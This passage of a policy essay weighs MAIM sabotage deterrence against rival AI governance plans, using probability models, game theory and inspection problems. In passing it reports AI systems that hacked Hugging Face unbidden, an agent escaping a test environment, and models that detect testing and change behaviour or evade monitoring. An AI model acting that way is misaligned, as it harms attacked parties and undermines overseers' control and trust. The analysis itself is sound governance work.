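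In direct answer to RAND, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because a racer that protects its project has less to spend on research. That is true, but protection also lowers the chance of sabotage. If C is 20 and the chance of sabotage is 80 percent, an unprotected racer expects to lose 2, so the threat deters it. If the racer can cut that chance to 40 percent by spending 20 on protection, it expects to gain 14, and races. Rivals who took the protection as proof of its intentions could respond more harshly, which would raise C, but this would again be a move towards punishment.

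Fear that a rival will carry on makes deterrence harder still. If a state expects to lose 30 by stopping because its rival might continue, and would lose the same 30 plus the extra 20 if sabotaged, the chance of sabotage has to exceed 83 percent instead of 78 to deter it. The danger of a catastrophe might not deter it either. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a worse disaster doesn't make a state less willing to deploy its AI, because waiting doesn't reduce the chance of disaster. Sabotage has the advantage of hurting only states that race. But a government also needs some assurance that its rival has stopped, and a threat against itself can't provide that.

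Abecassis allows that governments may be more cautious than these calculations suggest. A leader who faced a 60 percent chance of losing a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and some chance of war, might refuse the gamble even if the average result looked good. He also thinks fear or ambition could have the opposite effect. In the United States, where companies build the AI, a president wouldn't have to start the gamble himself. He could let the companies continue, worried that stopping them would throw away the country's chance of winning.

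### Blaming the race or the proposal

Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence. They are largely right about Arnold's objection. A nervous government could mistake a chip stockpile for a bid for dominance and attack, even if it had never heard of MAIM. The possibility of a sudden breakthrough and the gradual automation of research also come from the technology rather than from MAIM. Inspectors enforcing a treaty to limit AI would need to recognize a recursion just as much as a government threatening sabotage would.

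The other objections concern MAIM itself rather than the AI race. Sabotage might not stop a project, rivals might not believe the threat, and a racer might have too little to lose, but these are problems only for a policy that relies on threatening sabotage. Abecassis also found that the plan is circular, because a state needs transparency to make the threats that would win it transparency.

The danger of a false alarm depends on the policy. Under MAIM, states would prepare cyberattacks and leave their own datacenters exposed, so a false alarm could lead to an attack within days. Mazarr would have states spread out and protect their AI facilities, so that a government which misjudged its rival could wait more safely. But those protections would also make it harder to stop a state that really was seeking a monopoly. MAIM therefore carries more risk from mistaken attacks but offers a better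 chance of stopping a real bid for monopoly, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how common real bids are.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that without cooperative measures, if states are rational, "escalation is unavoidable". This seems to conflict with their claim that a state which foresaw a strong response would not race. If the prospect of attack deters rational states, they should be able to avoid escalation; otherwise, MAIM fails without the cooperation it is supposed to bring about. They may mean that escalation is unavoidable only when states don't clearly understand one another's limits. In that case, deterrence depends heavily on inspections and talks, and the more minimal forms of MAIM, which need no treaties, are probably the least stable.

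### Delaney's estimate

Unlike most of MAIM's critics, Delaney estimates the probability that the threat would deter. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose its status as a great power, or its ruling party, if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China would sabotage American AI effectively at 60 percent. If that happens too, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 percent.

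Delaney's 25 percent is his estimate of the chance that AI development slows by six months or more, not the chance that MAIM would work. A delay of six months would be enough, which is far short of states holding back for years. The slowdown need not be peaceful either, since his second premise counts Chinese attacks that cause a delay of this length. Because those attacks count, 25 percent seems too low for the event he describes. The first two premises already produce the delay, and their product is 42 percent. The third adds only that the United States then gives way.

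A threat that worked perfectly would lead to no attacks, because the United States would hold back before China had to act. Delaney's conclusion allows for this outcome, but his second premise excludes it, so his figure is closer to the chance that China sabotages American AI and prevails than to the chance that the threat deters.

Delaney multiplies the three probabilities on the assumption that the premises are mostly independent. He doesn't strictly need that assumption, because he estimates the second probability given that the first premise is true, and the third given that the first two are. Such probabilities can be multiplied even when the premises affect one another. But it is hard to make sure that the estimates really are conditional. Delaney observes that China would be less inclined to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard. If so, a Chinese attack would be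 some evidence that China had judged the United States likely to back down.

Suppose American leaders are equally likely to be cautious or bold, and China can tell which. If they are cautious, China attacks 90 percent of the time and the United States gives way 90 percent of the time. If they are bold, both figures are 30 percent. Each figure still averages 60 percent, but the chance of both happening is 45 percent instead of 36. This raises the overall estimate from 25 percent to about 32 percent. If Chinese leaders often misjudged American ones, the two would be less correlated and the estimate would be closer to Delaney's 25 percent. If only the averages of 70, 60 and 60 percent are known, the chance that all three premises hold could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

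### How 2026 changed the odds

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of an intelligence explosion were arguably already visible, because AI coding agents had become crucial to building new AI systems. This makes a recursion harder to treat as science fiction, so leaders may be more willing to act against one. It also makes the red line harder to find. A laboratory run by AI would have stood out when AI did little of the research elsewhere. Once AI does much of the research everywhere, a foreign agency has to discover how much the remaining humans still decide, which may not be written down.

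Inspecting a rival's models has also become harder. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response. An inspector might therefore wrongly conclude that a model is not worrying, even if the laboratory cooperated fully. Counting chips avoids this problem, which is an argument for Abecassis's earlier red lines.

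AI models that are better at hacking, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems, make sabotage more feasible. A state with such models might be able to attack many datacenters at once without missiles, which weakens Mazarr's claim that only nuclear weapons could reach hundreds of targets. But defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own flaws first. If the leading country has the best hacking models, it benefits most from them, but MAIM depends on the trailing country being able to sabotage the leader.

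If the models in the Hugging Face incident had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead of an American company, Beijing might have taken it for American sabotage, and OpenAI's explanation that nobody had ordered it would have sounded like the usual denial. Using small attacks to signal displeasure, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, becomes difficult once AI systems can carry out attacks that no government intended.

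Mazarr's dispersed facilities and the resilient industry that Frelinger and Mueller propose would make sabotage harder, though neither proposal is evidence of how far companies have spread out their most important work. Even moderate dispersal could make a large difference. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling any one site, the attempts are independent, and the project survives unless every site is disabled. The attacker then succeeds 81 percent of the time against two sites, which is just enough to deter a racer with a C of 20, but only 73 percent of the time against three, so the same racer goes ahead.

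A project split between three sites would probably run less efficiently, and losing one might halt it for a while, so the real threshold could be higher. But companies have ordinary reasons to build in more than one place, such as the supply of electricity. In doing so they could weaken MAIM unintentionally, and a government that wanted to keep its rivals' threats effective would have to stop them.

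## Whether mutual threats would lead to shared control

A government that stopped companies from spreading out their datacenters, to keep them vulnerable to rivals, would be deliberately preserving a danger. The superpowers did the same under assured destruction by leaving their own cities vulnerable. Keeping a danger as leverage instead of removing it was the fourth mark of a shared danger turned into national strategy.

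MAIM only partly resembles Cold War deterrence. During the Cold War, governments threatened each other with the weapons people feared, so they couldn't abolish the danger without giving up the threat. Under MAIM, people fear superintelligence, but governments threaten sabotage. If the threat works, nobody builds a superintelligence, and states leave datacenters exposed rather than hundreds of millions of people.

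But they would keep the means to build one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to keep making chips and training better models, so each year of successful deterrence would leave the leading countries closer to a recursion. A government could also use that as leverage, for example by hinting that it would start a recursion unless its rival lifted export controls. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence could slow AI development but probably not halt it for good. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and developers might eventually manage without the huge datacenters that are easy to find and attack. Whether MAIM removes the danger or only delays it therefore depends on what states do with the time they gain.

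### From threats to inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". A state that fears sabotage has a reason to show that its project is harmless, and a rival worried about that project has a reason to inspect it. Both should prefer being able to monitor and stop each other's projects to an all-out race. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would hurry to set up inspections or verify the location of chips without a strong reason, and they think the threat of sabotage provides one.

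They also argue that agreements without enforcement would fail. Wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect a violation and stop it. So even someone who strongly prefers a treaty to a standoff might want to keep the ability to sabotage.

Game theory gives this argument some support. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models a single encounter between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both end up sabotaging. Later versions of the model let the two countries meet repeatedly, which can change the result because a country that cheats may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds.

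Suppose two governments agree to limit their AI, and each gains 3 a month while both comply. A government that cheats unnoticed gains T a month instead. Once its rival finds out, the agreement collapses and each gets P a month from then on. If a government values each month's gain at 90 percent of the previous month's, cheating doesn't pay as long as the rival would discover it within k months, where

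0.9ᵏ ≥ (T − 3) / (T − P)

P might be 1 if the collapse only means that both sides race again, or −5 if it means constant sabotage. The table shows the longest delay before discovery at which cheating is still unprofitable.

| Monthly gain from cheating (T) | If both sides race afterwards (P = 1) | If both sides sabotage afterwards (P = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 2 months | 7 months |

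The threat of sabotage gives inspectors more time, which matters most when cheating is very profitable. But the government that punishes also gets −5 a month, so it would be tempted to forgive, and a rival that expected forgiveness might cheat anyway. The formula also assumes that punishment can still hurt the cheater. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, uses "breakout time" to mean how long a country would need to secretly advance beyond the permitted level of AI. If its rivals need longer than that to notice and respond, the size of the punishment makes no difference.

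Nathan Sears's theory is that talk of national survival crowds out joint action against shared dangers, which leads to the opposite prediction. Officials who have spent years planning attacks on a rival's laboratories may see the rival's offer of inspections as a trick and joint control as surrender. The agencies that prepare the sabotage would also gain budgets and influence, and they would probably have a say in whether their government agreed to give it up.

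Cold War history offers some support to both sides. The superpowers did reach verified agreements while threatening each other with destruction, but slowly. The agreements of 1972 relied mainly on satellites to count missiles and launchers, and the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The Soviet Union did not agree to let American inspectors into its missile bases until 1987, 38 years after its first atomic test, in a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. By then Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to end the rivalry, so the change of leader may have mattered more than the threats. The two countries inspected and limited their arsenals, but neither handed its weapons to a common authority like the one the United States had proposed in 1946. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for a transition after "some years", but if AI policy took as long as missile inspections did, the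 transition would come in the 2060s.

Iran is a more recent case, though the two sides were less evenly matched. After years of sabotage, sanctions and threats of bombing, it agreed in 2015 to unusually close inspection of its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018. In July 2025, shortly after American and Israeli aircraft had bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Pressure seems to have helped bring about inspections when Iran had something to gain from them, and the attack ended them. For MAIM, this suggests that a threat has to come with an offer, and that carrying out the threat could destroy the transparency it was meant to secure.

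A government's behavior in the months after it learns that a rival is ready to sabotage its AI project would be better evidence of which prediction was right than a signed treaty. Two frightened governments might sign a treaty after a serious accident even if they had never threatened each other. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the threatened government will offer access to its laboratories in exchange for access to its rival's, whereas if Sears was right, it will bury its datacenters, keep foreigners out and demand inspections only of the other side. No one can make this comparison yet, because neither the United States nor China has publicly made such a threat. China's refusal in 2026 to slow down when Americans asked does support the narrower claim that appeals alone achieve little.

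### What inspectors would have to find out

Inspectors would have to establish where a country's advanced chips are, what those chips are computing, and how much people still direct the research. Locating chips is the easiest of these tasks. Suppose a country declares 50 datacenters and is secretly breaking the rules in one of them. Inspectors who visit ten at random each month, and always recognize a violation, would have a 36 percent chance of finding it within two months and an 89 percent chance within ten. They would never find a datacenter that the country had not declared, unless they knew how many chips the country should have. Barnett and Scher therefore suggest starting to track all AI chips early, before anyone can hide many of them, and perhaps banning datacenters in bunkers or on submarines.

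Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, so a government can easily disguise one as the other. AI is also so deeply built into the economy and the armed forces that an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the uses apart would learn industrial and military secrets. Missile silos pose both problems to a lesser degree, because they have no civilian use and counting them reveals little about how the missiles work.

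Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to recognize by using watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. They think companies would join for benefits such as government contracts and access to markets. Such a cartel could help with autonomous weapons, but much less with a recursion, which would be as dangerous in a commercial laboratory as in a military one.

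To recognize a recursion, inspectors would probably need to interview people and watch them work, which satellites and chip counters cannot do. Logs of who approved which experiment would not be enough, because engineers might approve thousands of experiments a day without looking at them.

Vulnerability to sabotage makes shared control easier in some ways. Spies who can get into a rival's systems can check whether its declarations are true, and a rival that leaves its datacenters exposed gives some evidence that it isn't preparing to break out. But hackers who can corrupt a training run may also be able to corrupt the monitoring equipment, and whatever inspectors learn about a site's power supply and cooling would help someone attack it.

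Suppose a government deciding whether to let inspectors in has a project worth 100. Without inspections, there is a 30 percent chance that a nervous rival attacks and a 60 percent chance that an attack succeeds, so the expected loss is 18. Inspections would calm the rival, reducing the chance of an attack to 10 percent, but would also improve its targeting, raising the chance that an attack succeeds to 90 percent. The expected loss would fall to 9, so the government should accept inspections unless it would lose more than 9 through leaked secrets. If the original chance of attack had been only 5 percent, even inspections that removed the danger would have been worth just 3. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument holds in this example, since a greater threat of attack makes inspections more attractive.

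The arrangement stops working if the inspectors find something alarming. If they discover the project is much further along than the rival believed, for example, the chance of an attack might rise to 40 percent and the expected loss to 36. The governments with the most dangerous projects therefore have the most reason to keep inspectors out. Refusing would look suspicious, but a company guarding ordinary trade secrets would also refuse.

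All this also requires security that stops terrorists but not rival states. Barnett and Scher point out that this balance might not last, because the victim could learn of a weakness from each act of sabotage and repair it, until few were left. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". He adds that the United States would find it hard to make its AI industry vulnerable on purpose, since the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

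States could also make verification easier by dismantling some of their datacenters. Barnett and Scher mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the leading navies scrapped warships, as a model. If a country destroyed half its chips, it would need roughly twice as long to train a forbidden model. But if better algorithms cut the computation required to a third each year, the extra time would disappear in less than eight months, and the limit on chips would have to keep falling. If AI systems could already do AI research, countries might have to delete them, and inspectors could hardly prove that no copy survived.

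### Other ways to hold back

Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", would remove sabotage from the bargain. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and prepare their societies for harm from AI. Preparation is the main part, and includes much better computer security, protection for power and water supplies, and practice at running essential services when systems fail.

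This plan depends on his view of how superintelligence will arrive. He expects thousands of small steps, faster in some fields than in others, and years of testing and manufacturing before a discovery changes the balance of power. Neither country would then suddenly be able to dominate the other, so neither would have much reason to strike first. He is more worried about a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen or a model that causes harm on its own. One example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. No rival state was behind it, and threats between Washington and Beijing would not have prevented it.

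Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it makes striking first the policy, when under MAD neither side could gain by doing so. He would preserve the older arrangement by ensuring that a country could retaliate in several ways if its AI projects were attacked. His plan therefore still uses force, but to protect AI projects rather than stop them. If he is wrong that AI will progress gradually, his plan gives nobody the means to halt a reckless recursion, at home or abroad.

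Frelinger and Mueller go further in accepting whatever pace AI development takes. Their AGI Rideout strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter the new weapons that AI might give its adversaries, so that it could avoid disaster and keep its options open however the technology developed. The strategy requires neither trust nor a treaty, which makes it the easiest of these plans to start. It is also the one most clearly focused on a single country. A strong defence may discourage an adversary from using AI-designed weapons, but it can't protect the country from a superintelligence that has escaped everyone's control.

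The stated purpose of Barnett and Scher's preferred plan is humanity's survival. Countries would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development. They could then agree on a Halt, a worldwide moratorium that would last until researchers had good reason to think progress was safe, possibly for decades. Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three other futures: an American national project to win the AI race, light regulation much like today's, and a regime of threatened sabotage that resembles MAIM.

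They rate the chance of losing control of AI as medium under threatened sabotage, high under a national project or light regulation, and low under a Halt. They rate the risk of war under threatened sabotage as high, the same as under a national project and worse than under light regulation. These ratings are subjective judgments, and their institute has long favoured stopping AI development. The ratings are still informative, because they show that people who fear extinction above all give threatened sabotage some credit for slowing AI down. They also worry that even if the United States and China could promise not to dominate each other, both might rush towards superintelligence for the money.

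Barnett and Scher regard threatened sabotage as a possible step towards an Off Switch, since both require countries to be able to see and stop each other's projects. One of their research questions is what a "palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each other's datacenters would look like. Such a version would resemble the joint off-switch that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested. It might use much the same equipment as sabotage, but states would have agreed in advance when to use it. A government that accepted such rules would no longer hold the threat of sabotage purely as its own leverage.

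Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation is in each country's self-interest. They write that someone who favours racing sees a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0, so racing is better whatever the other country does. They then lower the payoffs for racing, because a race makes catastrophe more likely and the winner might not achieve domination.

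| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy here, but this is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. A country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. Any doubt that the rival will hold back would therefore favour racing. They warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, and they argue that restraint by one country makes restraint by the other more likely. Still, on the table's numbers, enforcement would have to impose a penalty of more than 1 on racing to make holding back better whatever the rival did.

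They suggest economic sanctions and "carefully crafted deterrence measures" as a starting point for that penalty. They think the delay could give researchers time to learn how to control AI, but they fear it might be badly spent. In their view, countries that threatened each other could train their AI systems to defeat an adversary, and a system trained to seek power over one group of people might be harder to control in general.

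The warning that MAIM could come to depend on missile threats alone is especially important because the plan is supposed to lead to cooperation. A large project could use its own AI systems to find and fix weaknesses faster than foreign hackers could exploit them, while better surveillance caught spies and saboteurs. A government that then mistook an ordinary datacenter for a secret project would have to choose between doing nothing and risking nuclear war. States that meant to move from threats to inspections would have to do so before their defences became that good.

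| Proposal | How it would reduce the danger | Whose survival it puts first | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Threatened sabotage, with inspections later | Mainly each state's | Each state decides when to attack a project |
| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Promises not to attack, and better preparation | Mainly each state's | Retaliation for attacks |
| Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout | Resilience and defences against new weapons | The United States' | To deter aggression |
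| Off Switch and Halt | Shared monitoring and limits on AI | Humanity's | To enforce agreed rules, if at all |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's cooperation | Verified agreements with penalties | Each state's, by avoiding a shared catastrophe | Sanctions, with deterrence as a possible stopgap |

Proposals that put the state first are generally easier for one government to begin alone. The proposals that would do most to prevent a recursion require either intrusive inspections or a willingness to attack. Mazarr and the RAND strategists avoid both requirements by abandoning the goal of preventing one.

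### Limits without threats between states

In November 2026 the companies building the most advanced models began to discuss limits of their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

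A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles: limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve, and a laboratory should pass each limit only after showing that it has adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

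OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* looks at AI through commercial, national and human "lenses" and accepts that countries increasingly see the best systems as vital. But it justifies the limits as a way to protect people in general, names no enemy, and would apply them to OpenAI's own models as well as everyone else's. In these respects, its approach is nearly the opposite of assured destruction.

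It also lacks what Hendrycks and Khoja think an agreement needs. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI argues that limits have to be shared because a cautious laboratory would otherwise fall behind, the same problem states have. It does have one example of restraint. In September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", though no foreign government had forced it to. But a company has its own reasons to pause after an alarming accident, and it can resume whenever it likes.

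Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, because laboratories "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Such self-improvement is close to the red line in MAIM. But he objected to basing a limit only on pretraining loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity. Pretraining loss measures what a model has learned from reading text, before developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code.

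*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks a laboratory could change its training to make its loss look worse without making the model less capable. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

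A treaty between governments would have the same trouble with measurement. An inspector who checked only the loss might certify the more dangerous of two models. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last would be the most useful for detecting a recursion, but it is much harder to measure from outside than the number of chips in a building.

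Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to provide some of the missing enforcement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposed principles, which include evaluators who work inside laboratories with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These evaluators could see whether people were still directing the research, which would be the hardest thing for foreign inspectors to learn. Such an American law would go well beyond the voluntary White House accord, but it would not bind Chinese laboratories.

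An American law that kept the leading laboratories from starting a recursion might still affect what China does. If Beijing could see that the law was working, it would have less reason to fear sudden domination or prepare sabotage. But Chinese officials would have to trust that Washington was enforcing the law and would not repeal it in a crisis. American officials who thought China was close behind would probably object that only their own side was slowing down.

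Within two weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic both published training figures that laboratories rarely share and that a foreign intelligence service might otherwise have tried to steal. They did this without being threatened with sabotage. But the two companies operate under the same government and courts, and neither has to worry that the other will use the figures to choose a target.
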